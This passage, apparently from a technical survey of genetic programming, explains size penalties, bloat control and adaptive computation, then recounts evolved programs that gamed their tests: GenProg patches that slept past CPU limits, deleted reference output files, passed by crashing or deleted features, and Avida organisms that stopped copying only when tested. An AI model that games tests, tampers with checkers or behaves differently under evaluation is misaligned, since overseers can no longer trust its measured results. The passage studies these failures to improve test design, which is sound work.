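With two symbols per variable and c = 2, adding up the scoring combinations shows that a random program scores on about 13% of the variables. The chance that 66 independent random programs all miss a particular variable is about 0.87⁶⁶, or 1 in 10,000. With 100 variables, the chance that all 66 programs miss at least one of the same variables is at most about 1%. Joining programs can bring their scattered pairs together, whereas a search with one program has only that program's pairs.

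Kötzing and colleagues proved that joining with the tie-break efficiently solves three versions of the problem: this one, one in which a variable scores when at least two-thirds of its copies are positive, and the one with a bonus for extra copies. A search by single changes fails only on the first version when it uses the tie-break, but it fails on the bonus version without it. The tie-break was therefore harmful only when the search had no other way to get the missing pairs.

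The result is less informative about ordinary genetic programming. Kötzing and colleagues describe their crossover as far from practical applications, and their score only counts symbols, wherever they are in the tree, so a joined program keeps what both parents had achieved. Joining two programs that each sort some lists correctly may not preserve what both achieved, because the second program to run may undo the work of the first.

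### Shrinking without a penalty in Tierra

Programs can shrink under selection even without a size penalty. Thomas Ray's Tierra (1991) was a simulated world of machine-code programs that copied themselves. The programs shared a block of memory and took turns on the processor. Random errors changed some of the copies, and when memory filled up, the system deleted programs to make room. Ray gave the programs no task or score. A program spread if it copied itself quickly, which favored short programs because they had fewer instructions to copy.

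Ray's first program, the ancestor, had 80 instructions. Its smallest descendants that could still copy themselves without help had 22. Parasites of 45 instructions also appeared. They had lost the code for copying and ran a neighbouring program's copying code instead, so they could spread only while such programs were close by.

The programs did not shrink to single instructions, because a program that could neither copy itself nor use a neighbour's code left no descendants. Being short therefore helped only programs that got copied. In a search that subtracts a size penalty from the score, the system does the copying, so a tiny program can have many offspring without doing its task. The parasites, however, show that a program can also drop an essential function when something around it supplies that function.

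### Runs in which size pressure did no harm

Many searches use size pressure without collapsing. In *Genetic Programming, Validation Sets, and Parsimony Pressure* (2006), Gagné, Schoenauer and colleagues evolved programs that sorted real data into two classes, such as benign and malignant tumours. They used populations of 1,000 programs for 100 generations and compared runs with and without a tie-break on size. They ran each method 100 times on each data set and measured the error on data that the search had not used.

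On the breast-cancer data, the tie-break reduced the average size of the best programs from 83 nodes to 22, while the error on unseen data rose only from 3.4% to 3.5%. The search also needed 78% less computation. On a set of credit applications, the average size fell from 175 nodes to 142 and the error from 29.3% to 29.1%. On three other data sets, covering contraceptive choice, radar signals and diabetes, the tie-break changed the error by no more than half a percentage point.

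The large difference in savings may come from the number of ties. The breast-cancer programs made only about 11 mistakes on their training data, so many of them probably had equal scores. The credit programs made about 200, so their scores could vary more.

Collapse was unlikely in these searches because the tie-break never selected a smaller program over a more accurate one, and because the searches used several kinds of mutation as well as crossover. The results therefore don't show that a subtracted penalty would have been equally safe.

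Gagné and colleagues also held back a third of the training data and used it to choose the final program from the non-dominated ones. Together with the tie-break, this reduced the average program size to 6.5 nodes on the breast-cancer data, with an error of 3.3%. On the credit data, the average size was 55 nodes and the error was 29.6%. Much of the code in the larger programs evidently did not improve their accuracy on new cases.

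One argument for small programs is that they should do better on new data, since a large program can memorise more of its training examples. These experiments support a weaker claim, that programs can be much smaller without doing worse. Gagné and colleagues cite several studies that used parsimony pressure to improve performance on new data, but also one in which a bias towards simple solutions sometimes increased the error. They caution that too much emphasis on simplicity can prevent a search from finding a more complex, more accurate program.

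Later experiments on fitting formulas to data combined size control with protection for diversity, as de Jong and colleagues had done. *Parsimony Measures in Multi-objective Genetic Programming* (2019) compared several secondary objectives on benchmark problems. Searches that included both diversity and small size among their objectives gave the best balance between accuracy and compactness.

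## Ways to limit program size without collapse

A regulariser is a rule that designers add to scoring or selection to stop a search from drifting to degenerate solutions. For program size, it has to stop endless growth without pushing the population towards single-node programs. Most of the rules below limit growth well, but whether they also avoid collapse depends on how they treat small programs that perform badly.

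### Limits on depth and size

The oldest method is a hard limit on a tree's depth, which is its number of levels. After crossover or mutation, the system rejects any child that is too deep. This caps time and memory only loosely, because a binary tree with 17 levels can hold 131,071 nodes. The rule treats all programs within the limit the same, so it creates no pressure towards tiny ones. It also doesn't prevent collapse from other causes, such as crossover without mutation.

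If the limit is below the size of the smallest correct program, the search can't succeed. A common rule of thumb is to set the limit 50% to 200% above an estimate of that size, but designers rarely know the size beforehand.

When a child program exceeds the size limit, many systems replace it with a copy of a parent. Parents close to the limit produce oversized children most often, so the system copies them more often than other programs, and the population fills up with programs that only just fit. Depth limits tend to produce bushy trees in which most branches reach the bottom level, while limits on the number of nodes produce long, stringy ones. To avoid this buildup of programs near the limit, the system can give the oversized child a fitness of zero or repeat the crossover at different points.

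A limit can also change during the run. Silva (2008), in *Controlling Bloat*, raised or lowered the permitted depth or size according to the best solution found so far. A program over the limit could enter the population only if it beat that solution, and the limit then rose to fit it. The designer no longer has to guess the final size, but the limit still excludes a larger program that would become useful only after another change.

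Silva's second method capped the total number of nodes in the population. When there were too few nodes for every program, the system discarded some programs. With a cap of 50,000 nodes, for example, a population can hold 500 programs of 100 nodes but only 100 programs of 500 nodes. Bloat then reduces the variety of programs instead of slowing the search. Across four test problems, the moving limits controlled bloat more efficiently than the population cap, and the two methods matched some of the best existing ones without adding any settings for the designer to choose.

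### Choosing parents by quality and size

A tie-break on size has little effect when fitness is a sum of small numerical errors, because two programs rarely tie exactly.

Luke and Panait's remedy was to sort programs into buckets of similar fitness and treat all those in a bucket as tied, with ties going to the smaller program. Wider buckets therefore put more pressure on size. In one version, the buckets at the bottom of the ranking hold more programs than those at the top, so size matters most among the worst programs. This protects good large programs from the pressure on size, but nearly every program is poor at the start of a run, and populations collapse under those conditions.

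Double tournament, also from Luke and Panait, selects parents by both fitness and size. An ordinary tournament draws a few programs at random and makes the fittest a parent. In a double tournament, the winners of two such contests meet in a final, which the smaller program wins with a fixed probability, such as 70%, however large the gap in their fitness. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide how many more tests a program must pass to justify an extra node.

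The rule still pushes towards small programs when size and quality are unrelated. Suppose the two finalists differ by 10 nodes on average. Choosing between them with equal probability would give a program of average size, but choosing the smaller one 70% of the time lowers the expected size by 2 nodes. Crossover doesn't change the average, so the population shrinks by about 2 nodes in that generation. The shrinking slows as sizes become more alike, but it stops only when larger programs win enough of the fitness contests to offset the preference for smaller ones.

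The Tarpeian method gives the worst possible fitness to a random share of the programs that are larger than average, without running them, which saves time. If a population has programs of 1, 5, 9, 13 and 17 nodes, the two above the average of 9 contain two-thirds of the nodes. Skipping half of the above-average programs would save about a third of the computation on average.

Dabhi and Chaudhary (2012), in *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions*, note that the method doesn't require knowing in advance how large a solution will be. They warn that it becomes too aggressive when the share of programs it rejects is large, because it rejects big programs without considering how good they are. If the system rejected every program larger than average, the average would fall in each generation, and the threshold would fall with it.

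### Quotas for each size

Operator equalisation controls the whole distribution of program sizes. As Dabhi and Chaudhary describe it, the designer specifies how often the search should sample programs of each length, and the system accepts or rejects each new program with a probability that depends on its length.

For example, a designer might want 100 of 1,000 programs to have between 1 and 10 nodes, 300 to have between 11 and 50, and the rest to have between 51 and 150. Once the smallest size group is full, the system rejects new programs of that size, even if they have the best scores. This protects against collapse more directly than a depth limit, which only stops programs from growing too deep.

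The method depends on the chosen distribution. If correct programs need 200 nodes, the quotas in this example exclude all of them, and if they need 12, the search spends most of its time on programs that are too large. The system also has to create and discard many children. A quota guarantees that larger programs are present, but not that their additional code is useful.

### A comparison of nine methods

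In *A Comparison of Bloat Control Methods for Genetic Programming* (2006), Luke and Panait combined nine methods with a depth limit, because their experiments had shown that combining a depth limit with a size rule generally worked better than using either alone. The methods included double tournament, the Tarpeian method, tie-breaking with buckets and a plain subtracted penalty.

Luke and Panait used populations of 1,000 programs on four standard problems: guiding a simulated ant along a trail of food, fitting a polynomial, and two logic problems (five-input parity and an 11-input multiplexer). They looked for settings that made programs smaller without making the best program worse, first on each problem separately and then across all four.

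The researchers were surprised that the plain subtracted penalty performed best across the four problems. It was one of the oldest methods and had the most obvious danger. The researchers warned that excessive pressure makes programs smaller at the expense of fitness.

Four problems are too few to show that one penalty weight is safe in general. A weight that suits all four may still be too high for a task where programs score poorly until they are nearly complete. The result does show that a subtracted penalty can work as well as more elaborate rules when its weight is right, so the main difficulty is choosing the weight.

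### Recalculating the penalty weight

Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, derived a way to recalculate the weight of the size penalty during the run. They reason that crossover moves code between programs without changing the average size, so any expected change in the average must come from selection.

Suppose a population has n programs, and program i has size sᵢ and fitness fᵢ. If the chance of becoming a parent is proportional to fitness, that chance is fᵢ / (n f̄), where f̄ is the average fitness. The expected size of a parent is then

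Σ sᵢfᵢ / (n f̄).

The covariance of size and fitness is the average of sᵢfᵢ minus the product of the two averages, s̄f̄. Subtracting s̄ from the expected parent size therefore gives

expected change in average size = Cov(s, f) / f̄.

Poli and McPhee relate this result to Price's theorem, a formula from evolutionary biology that links the change in a trait's average to the trait's covariance with fitness. When program size has a positive covariance with fitness, the average program size in the population grows.

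With a subtracted penalty, the covariance of size with the score is

Cov(s, f) − λ Var(s),

which is zero when

λ = Cov(s, f) / Var(s).

This is the slope b from the earlier account of collapse. If λ is set equal to b in every generation, selection favours neither larger nor smaller programs.

A population of four programs is enough to work through the calculation. Their average size is 5 and their average fitness is 2.5.

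| Size | Fitness | Size minus average | Fitness minus average | Product | Score at λ = 0.6 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 1 | −3 | −1.5 | 4.5 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 2 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.6 |
| 8 | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0.2 |

The products add up to 12, so the covariance is 12/4, or 3. The squared size differences add up to 20, so the variance is 20/4, or 5. This gives λ = 3/5 = 0.6, and the covariance after the penalty is 3 − 0.6 × 5 = 0.

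Without the penalty, the expected parent size is 6.2, so the average would rise by 1.2 nodes in one generation. With the penalty, some scores are negative and can't be used as selection probabilities. Adding 2 to every score fixes this without changing the covariance, and the expected parent size is then exactly 5.

The weight can also be negative, in which case subtracting the penalty rewards size. If the fitness values in the table ran the other way, with 5 for the smallest program and 1 for the largest, the covariance would be −3 and λ would be −0.6. The two-node program would still have the best score, but the larger programs would gain enough to keep the average program size at 5, even though small programs were already winning. Replacing negative weights with zero, as a designer who wants compact code might do, would remove this protection against shrinking.

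In the invented sorting populations described earlier, the method helps in the early population but not in the later one. In the early population, a fixed weight of 0.1 ranked the single node first. The covariant weight is 0.075, which instead favours a 13-node program that passes two tests, with a score of 1.025 against 0.925 for the single node. In the later population, quality rises linearly with size, and the covariant weight is 0.5. All five programs then score exactly 0.5, so a program that passes nine tests is no more likely to become a parent than one that passes only one.

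The rule is a poor choice when programs must grow for the search to make progress. Poli and McPhee also derived weights that make average program size follow a target that can rise and fall during a run. On the 6-multiplexer, for example, the target could stay at 150 nodes for 500 generations, rise by one node per generation, or oscillate between 100 and 200 nodes.

Even a constant average size does not guarantee a healthy population, since half the programs could have one node and the other half 299. The derivation also assumes that selection is proportional to the score, but many systems use tournaments, which depend only on rank. If the system draws two of the four programs in the table at random, with repeats allowed, and picks the better one, the expected parent size is 5.25 with the charge and 6.125 without it, so the charge removes most of the growth but not all of it. The system must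 also keep the original fitness values, because the charged score does not show whether a program has solved the task.

*Overfitting detection and adaptive covariant parsimony pressure for symbolic regression* (2011) describes a version of covariant parsimony pressure that responds to overfitting, in which programs fit the training data but do worse on new data. It lowers the average program size when overfitting appears and otherwise lets it grow. It detects overfitting from the correlation between fitness on the training data and on separate validation data. The method reduced overfitting on both real data sets tested, which is encouraging but narrow evidence.

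### Simplifying a finished program

A designer who mainly wants a small final program can simplify it after the search ends. This shortens the program while keeping its behaviour on the training cases, and it can't cause a population to collapse because breeding has stopped. By contrast, Dabhi and Chaudhary report that editing out redundant code during the search can make the population settle too early on one kind of solution.

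In *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017) studied programs in Push, a language designed for genetic programming. Removing almost any piece of a Push program leaves a valid program. Their method removes a piece or two at random and runs the shorter program on every training case. If the error on every case is unchanged, it keeps the shorter program, and otherwise it restores the old one. It repeats this 10,000 times, which takes as many program evaluations as ten generations with a population of 1,000.

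The researchers took programs that had passed all their training cases on 24 problems, most of them from introductory programming courses. They simplified each program 100 times with each of five variants of the method. On most problems, the average size fell by half or more. The choice of variant made little difference.

Simplification also raised the share of programs that passed all held-out tests from 65% to 76%. Among programs that had failed a held-out test, 34% of the simplified versions passed. Among those that had passed, about 1.3% of the simplified versions failed. Simplification broke some programs more often. One program for the Double Letters problem often stopped working on new inputs, and with the basic variant only 37 of its 100 simplified versions passed.

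Removing code that has no effect on the training cases may improve a program's results on new cases, where that code can still produce wrong answers. But rewriting x + 0 as x leaves every possible output unchanged, so it can't make a program better or worse on new data.

Programs that ended up with fewer than about 25 elements were especially likely to start passing the held-out tests. Helmuth and colleagues suggest that programs that stayed large contained many parts fitted to individual training cases. They caution that the results may depend on Push and the kind of problem. PushGP, the system that evolved the programs, doesn't have the general tendency to bloat that tree-based systems have.

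If a branch handles a rare input that no training case includes, removing the branch doesn't change the training error, and the method will keep the shorter program. Held-out tests may reveal the loss, but only if they include that input.

### Aiming for an amount of computation

Subtracting a penalty for resource use always rewards using less. A designer can instead choose a target amount and penalise departures from it, as with the target sizes in covariant parsimony pressure. Research on neural networks has explored both kinds of penalty on the number of computation steps.

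*Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Alex Graves, 2016) penalizes a network for every step it takes. The network can take several steps on one input before moving to the next. At each step it produces a halting value between 0 and 1, and it stops when the values add up to almost 1. If the first three values are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, the total passes 1 at the third step. The first two steps account for 0.8, leaving a remainder of 0.2.

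The step cost is the number of steps plus the remainder, or 3.2 in this example. Training minimises

task error + λ × step cost.

The number of steps changes in jumps, so training can't adjust it by small changes to the network's weights, but the remainder changes smoothly. Larger halting values in the first steps shrink the remainder, and once these values are large enough, the network stops a step earlier. For a given task error, fewer steps always give a better score, just as smaller programs do under a size penalty. Graves found that results were sensitive to λ and considered this a significant weakness of the method.

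*PonderNet*, which Andrea Banino, Jan Balaguer and Charles Blundell published in 2021, replaced the step cost. In their system, the network computes a probability of stopping at each step if it hasn't already stopped. Together, these probabilities give a distribution p over the number of steps. The designer chooses a target distribution q, and training minimises

expected task error + β × Σ p(n) ln(p(n)/q(n)).

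The sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. It is zero when the two are the same, and β sets how much any difference matters.

PonderNet penalizes a network when its distribution of stopping times diverges from a target geometric distribution, in which the chance of stopping is the same at every step. If that chance is 0.2, the average is 5 steps. A network that always stops after one step has a divergence of ln(1/0.2), or 1.61, while one that matches the target has a divergence of zero. Using less computation than the target therefore no longer lowers the penalty automatically.

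The geometric target is still biased toward stopping early, because it gives the first step the highest probability. A network that always stops at step 5 therefore has a higher divergence (2.50) than one that always stops at step 1. The penalty encourages a spread of step counts around a chosen average, but it doesn't encourage a network to use exactly that average every time.

Banino and colleagues compared PonderNet with Graves's method on a parity task. The results of Graves's method depended strongly on the penalty weight. PonderNet solved the task with most of the target distributions they tried, but failed when the target average was only about one step. The designer still has to choose a target, but an average number of steps is easier to interpret than a penalty weight.

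In 2025, Rui-Jie Zhu and colleagues applied a related idea to language models in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. Their models, called Ouro, pass text through the same layers up to four times. If they were trained only to reduce prediction error, they would tend to use all four passes, the opposite of collapse, because later passes usually give better predictions.

The researchers added a reward for entropy, which is high when a model spreads its stopping probabilities evenly over the passes. This reward is equivalent to PonderNet's divergence with a target that gives every pass the same probability. Always stopping after the first pass and always stopping after the fourth both have a divergence of ln 4, or 1.39, so this target does not favor less computation. In a second training stage, they adjusted only the part of the model that controls when it stops, based on whether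 another pass improved the prediction.

Ouro models with 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights matched models with up to 12 billion on many benchmarks. This shows that researchers could use the entropy reward in a large model without the number of passes collapsing to one. The comparison tests the whole design and its training on 7.7 trillion tokens (pieces of text), so it doesn't show how much the entropy reward contributed.

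### When a do-nothing program passes the tests

None of these methods helps if a do-nothing program passes the tests, as the empty-list program did when the sorting tests checked only the order of the output. The Tarpeian method, for example, does not penalize that program because it is smaller than average.

Operator equalisation and covariant parsimony pressure can keep larger programs in the population, but they don't make those programs sort. If every program passes every test, size and fitness have no covariance, so λ is zero and correct programs have no advantage over useless ones of any size. Simplification can turn a correct program into one that does nothing, because deleting the code that fills the list doesn't change any test result. A target for the number of steps doesn't ensure sorting either, because a program can run for that many steps and then return an empty list.

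## Evolved programs that idled or tampered under test

Several well-known degenerate programs came from GenProg, which repairs faulty C programs by genetic programming. People often retell these cases together, but their causes differed. A limit on processor time contributed to one case, in which programs slept. The others resulted from faults in the tests or the software that ran them, and involved no penalty on resource use.

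### How GenProg searches for a repair

A user gives GenProg a faulty program and a set of tests. At least one test fails because of the fault. The others pass and represent behaviour that the repair has to preserve. *Current challenges in automatic software repair* (Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer, 2013) describes each member of the population as a patch, a list of edits to the original program. An edit deletes a statement, inserts one or replaces one with another. GenProg copies every statement it inserts from elsewhere in the same program.

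GenProg scores a patch's fitness by a weighted count of the tests that the patched program passes, usually with more weight on the tests that expose the fault. A patch that doesn't compile scores zero. Running time, memory and program length don't affect the score. The search has a time limit (12 hours in the largest experiment), but this doesn't affect how patches rank. GenProg can shorten a patch by removing unneeded edits, but only after the search has ended with a patch that passes every test.

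### Programs that slept

Random edits can easily produce an infinite loop, for instance by deleting the line that advances a counter. In one GenProg project, the researchers limited each program's CPU time to catch such loops, but some programs escaped the limit by sleeping forever. Weimer's 2013 keynote slides, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*, describe the case in one line, and a later article by Lehman and colleagues describes it in two sentences. The two accounts aren't independent, because Weimer helped develop GenProg and co-wrote the later article.

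Neither account records how often sleeping programs appeared or how they did on the other tests. A program that slept before producing any output would fail every test that expects an answer. It would have low fitness and few offspring, so it would waste the researchers' time without spreading. But if it slept after producing its output, or if a test accepted no output as a pass, it might score as well as a working program. Lehman and colleagues describe the sleeping programs as a response to the limit, but without the programs' scores, nobody can tell whether selection favoured them or random edits kept producing them.

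The CPU limit was a hard cut-off, so it didn't reward low CPU use, but it could make sleeping look more common than it was. Suppose 100 programs in a generation never finish, 98 because they loop and two because they sleep. The limit stops the 98 that loop, so a researcher who then looks at the stuck processes finds only the two that sleep.

Lehman and colleagues report that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour eventually led to working repairs in all the GenProg cases they describe. They don't say which change dealt with the sleeping programs, though a limit on wall-clock time would have stopped them.

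Weimer lists the sleeping programs under sandboxing (isolating untrusted code), separately from the cases of poor tests. Other programs on the same slide killed the command shell that had started them, or emailed the developers so often that Amazon, whose computers GenProg was using, warned them about spam. Some allocated memory in an infinite loop until Linux began killing processes to free memory, sometimes including GenProg itself. The programs had no individual memory limits, which would have contained the damage.

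GenProg's developers had prepared for infinite loops during testing but not during compilation. Some language interpreters run part of their own code while they are being built, so a bad patch can make the build run forever.

### Faults in the tests

When MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only that the output was in order. GenProg's repair made the program always return an empty list. This is a real counterpart to the one-node program in the earlier sorting example, though it involved no resource penalty. According to Weimer, adding tests led to a better repair, so some of the new tests must have checked more than order.

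One version of GenProg repaired assembly code and compiled programs. It scored each program by comparing its output with the correct output, stored in a reference file. After several generations, many patches suddenly had perfect scores, although the patched programs were clearly still broken. Lehman and colleagues explain that one program had deleted the reference files when it ran, after which the comparison gave every program in the population a perfect score. In Weimer's shorter account, the program that deleted the file also produced no output.

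The score measured only the difference between two outputs, with no penalty for resource use. The empty-list program had raised only its own score, but deleting the reference files changed every program's score, so selection could no longer separate good patches from bad ones. Storing those files where the programs under test can't write would prevent this.

One of GenProg's earliest tasks was to repair nullhttpd, a web server of 5,575 lines. Browsers send data to a web server with POST requests, which state how much data they contain. Nullhttpd did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send a negative number, make the server write past the end of a block of memory, and crash it or take control of it. The researchers supplied one test for this attack and five for ordinary behaviour, such as fetching the home page. With these tests, GenProg removed the POST function. After the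 researchers added a sixth test of ordinary behaviour, GenProg found a high-quality repair.

The result depended on which behaviour the tests covered. Le Goues and colleagues describe an even simpler patch, which makes the server ignore every request. The table compares this patch with the one GenProg found and with a proper repair, assuming the added test sent an ordinary POST request.

| Tests in use | Ignores all requests | POST removed | Length checked |
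|---|---|---|---|
| Attack only | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Attack and page request | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Attack, page request and ordinary POST | Fails | Fails | Passes |

GenProg could have repaired nullhttpd properly by copying a length check from another part of the program. It removed POST instead, though not because of any resource penalty. With the original tests, both patches had the same fitness, so GenProg could stop at whichever it found first. A size penalty would have favoured the patch that removed POST.

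### A crash that counted as a pass

The tests for PHP, a programming language for websites, had a different flaw. GenProg's harness started PHP's own test script and read its result. Weimer reports that the harness and the script used different encodings for that result, and that GenProg found a version of PHP that would pass by always crashing.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) give the line of code responsible in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. When a process ends, Linux reports a number whose upper eight bits hold the program's exit code and whose lower bits show whether a crash ended it. The harness discarded the lower eight bits and accepted the patch if the rest was zero. An ordinary failure with exit code 1 is reported as 256, which becomes 1, so the harness rejected the patch. A segmentation fault, a crash caused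 by an illegal use of memory, is reported as 11, which becomes 0, so the harness accepted the patch.

PHP's test script was written in PHP, and the harness ran it with the patched version of PHP. A bad patch could therefore crash the script or make it report success when a test had failed. GenProg had reported patches for 28 of 44 PHP defects, but only five of those defects had a patch that produced the correct output on all the tests. By 2015, the developers had corrected the crash error but were still running the tests with the patched version. Again, there was no penalty on time or memory.

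Some of the tests that came with large open-source programs did not depend on the program's behaviour. Weimer describes one that passed if the date was earlier than 31 December 2012. Another generated a random identifier beginning with 999 and, because of a typing error, checked whether it began with 9996. If all values of the next digit were equally likely, a correct program would pass that test only one time in ten.

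### Organisms that stopped copying themselves under test

Avida, like Tierra, is a simulated world of programs that copy themselves. Its programs, called digital organisms, receive numbers and can perform operations on them. An organism that performs a rewarded operation runs its code faster, so it copies itself faster.

Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, was studying how organisms cope with high mutation rates. He wanted to separate any robustness they evolved from the advantage they gained by performing tasks. According to Lehman and colleagues, he set Avida to pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, Avida removed it. Ofria expected this to stop copying rates from rising.

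The organisms' replication rates stayed level at first and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers. The organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers, so they appeared not to reproduce. Discover magazine (2005) had reported the case 15 years before Lehman and colleagues, quoting Ofria as saying that the organisms "play dead". In its account, they instead stopped processing the numbers, which would have removed their speed advantage without necessarily stopping them from copying.

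An organism can behave this way without understanding that it is under test. Suppose a mutation stops an organism from copying itself when it receives certain numbers. If those are the test inputs, the mutant looks slow, so Avida keeps it. The mutation does little harm in the normal environment, where the inputs vary. The mutant's descendants also have a measured replication rate of zero, so later mutations can make them faster in the normal environment without the test detecting it.

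Ofria then gave the test environment random inputs with the same distribution as those in the normal environment. This helped, but copying rates still rose. Some organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only part of the time, at random. An organism that performs a task half the time has a 50% chance of not performing it during the test. If it survives, it can perform the task later and copy itself faster.

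In a simplified version with one test and one later opportunity, an organism that performs the task with probability p survives the test with probability 1 − p. The chance that it both survives and later performs the task is

p(1 − p),

which is highest when p is one half, at 25%. Testing each mutant more often would not remove the problem. Ten tests in a row would let through only one in 1,024 of the organisms that perform the task half the time, but about 35% of those that perform it one time in ten.

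Ofria finally stopped the increase by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and, during the run, removing any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. He probably did this after the *Discover* article, in which he said he couldn't get the organisms to stop adapting.

The speed limit contributed to this result by removing organisms that tested as fast and keeping fast ones that the test missed. Better tests of the tasks would not have helped, because the organisms could perform the tasks correctly. As with the sleeping programs, the measurement missed the behaviour the limit was meant to control.

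### Repairs that amounted to deletions

In 2012, GenProg's developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 defects in eight open-source programs totaling 5.1 million lines. Qi and colleagues examined its patches for these defects, along with patches from two related systems. RSRepair uses random search in place of genetic programming, and AE tries to avoid testing patches that are equivalent to one another. They ran each patched program on the original test inputs and checked the output. For each patch that passed, they checked whether it was correct and whether it had the same effect as deleting one statement or block of code, or inserting one return or exit command.

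| System | Patches examined | Correct output on all tests | Equivalent to one deletion | Defects correctly repaired |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 104 | 2 of 105 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 37 | 2 of 24 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 22 | 3 of 105 |

Most of the GenProg patches did not produce the correct output on the tests they were counted as passing. For libtiff, an image-handling library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited with code zero. GenProg accepted 155 libtiff patches, and 137 gave a wrong result on at least one test input.

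The developers' description of GenProg's patches had suggested a more even mixture. In an earlier set of 16 repairs, Le Goues and colleagues counted seven that inserted code, seven that deleted it and two that did both. The two studies covered different patches, and they also differed in method, since Le Goues and colleagues classified patches by the edits they made and Qi and colleagues by their effect. For example, a patch that inserts a return statement adds a line to the program but stops the code below it from running.

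GenProg often deleted code even though its fitness function did not reward short programs. Qi and colleagues often found that only one test used the faulty feature, so removing the feature made that test pass without affecting the others. The fitness function also gave the search little guidance. Most defects had only one failing test, so a patch could raise the score only by making that test pass. A single deletion is easier to find by chance than a repair that needs several edits.

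To test this explanation, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality. It deletes code, makes a condition always true or always false, or inserts a return statement. Kali considered at most 1,700 patches for each defect on which it succeeded. Its patches passed all the tests for 27 defects and were correct for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg. For two of those three, the developers had also just deleted an if statement.

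Martinez, Durieux and colleagues (2016), in *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs*, found a similar pattern in Java. They wrote their own versions of GenProg and Kali and ran them on 224 bugs in four widely used projects. Their GenProg found patches that passed the tests for 27 bugs, and their Kali, which only deletes code, did so for 22. These two and a third system, which repairs conditions, produced 84 patches. The researchers judged 11 correct and 61 incorrect, and could not decide about the other 12 without expert knowledge of the software.

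Some of the deletions in the C programs were dangerous. One libtiff defect came from a faulty check for numbers too large to store. The patches removed the check, which restored an old security hole that let a remote attacker run code. A patch for gzip, a compression program, left it unable to decompress ordinary files. Other patches removed the code that releases memory, so the programs would gradually use more memory as they ran. A penalty on memory use would have counted against those patches, but a penalty on size would have favoured most deletions because they make a program shorter.

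Better tests eliminated the incorrect patches but did not lead GenProg to correct ones. Qi and colleagues repaired the test scripts, added tests that exposed the faults in the earlier patches, and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all incorrect. After the researchers added a test for each of those defects, GenProg found no patches. It had succeeded after one extra test on nullhttpd, where its search could find a correct repair. On the larger benchmark, correct repairs may have been outside the edits GenProg could make, or too hard for it to find. Qi and colleagues mention another system whose possible edits included correct repairs for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could have made only three of those repairs.

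The benchmark also made GenProg look worse in one respect. According to Qi and colleagues, 36 of its 105 supposed defects were deliberate changes to what a program did, so there was no bug to repair.

### Whether a deletion matters in practice

In their 2025 retrospective, Le Goues and colleagues argue that removing a function doesn't always affect a program's users. Their evidence comes from a web server running a version of PHP with a security hole in its text-replacement function. They imagined a system that would detect an attack, pause the server, get a patch from GenProg and install it automatically. They tested the idea with 130,000 past web requests, plus 12,000 that used PHP.

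Pausing for repairs would have delayed 2% of requests. A patch could close the security hole but also stop PHP from replacing single characters. Even so, the share of PHP requests whose results differed by even one byte was not statistically different from zero.

This supports the claim that some deletions are harmless, but only for one kind of fault on one server. A site that often replaces single characters would have had a different result. Rare failures are also possible, because even if none of 12,000 independent requests had differed, the true rate could plausibly have been as high as one in 4,000.

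Le Goues and colleagues also argue that comparing a patch with the human developer's repair is probably too strict, because a program can have many acceptable repairs. This objection is weaker against Qi and colleagues, who had a test exposing the fault in every patch they called incorrect. The two groups therefore disagree mostly about whether the inputs that trigger those faults matter to users. For a server under attack with no operator available, losing a rarely used function may be better than leaving a serious security hole open. The libtiff patches reopened a security hole, so that defence doesn't apply to them.

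### Three programs that no test suite should accept

GenProg's developers began checking their tests before each search by confirming that the original program compiled, passed the tests of ordinary behaviour and failed the tests that exposed the fault. Weimer says these checks caught a large share of their early problems reproducing bugs.

He also suggests asking whether an empty program, an infinite loop or a program that always crashes could pass a given test. A test that passes any program that ends within ten seconds accepts both the empty program and the crashing one. A test that only checks that a particular error message is absent from the output may accept all three.

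Running an empty program would have exposed the flaw in the sorting tests and in the libtiff scripts that checked only the exit code. Running a version of PHP that always crashed would have revealed the error in GenProg's harness. In the nullhttpd example, the attack test checks whether the server is still running, so an infinite loop could pass it. Such a test can still be useful if others in the suite reject the loop.

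These checks are less effective against programs that do part of the job. The original nullhttpd tests included page requests, which all three useless programs would fail, but the server without POST still passed. The checks would also have missed the danger to the reference files, because an empty program fails the comparison while the correct output is there. A sleeping program is also worth trying if the test system limits only CPU time.

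## Software made faster or smaller by losing functions

GenProg starts with a faulty program and looks for one that passes more tests. Genetic improvement applies much the same search to a program that already works. It makes many altered copies, runs them on a set of tests, and favours those that still pass while using less time, memory or energy.

Starting from working software avoids some of the dangers described earlier. The population contains a correct program from the start, so tiny programs are less likely to take over before the search finds a correct one. The original program also supplies the expected answer for any input, so designers can create as many tests as they have time to run. The main remaining risk is that the search removes something the tests don't check.

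### Why deletion is the easiest improvement

Suppose a function checks that the month in a date is between 1 and 12, and prints an error message if it isn't. If every test uses a valid date, a version without the check passes the same tests in less time. Deleting the check takes one edit, whereas a faster algorithm might need many edits that only work together.

The kind of penalty determines which code is at risk. Under a penalty on time, deleting only the code that prints the error message gains nothing, because that code never runs during the tests. Under a penalty on size, deleting it is as worthwhile as deleting the check.

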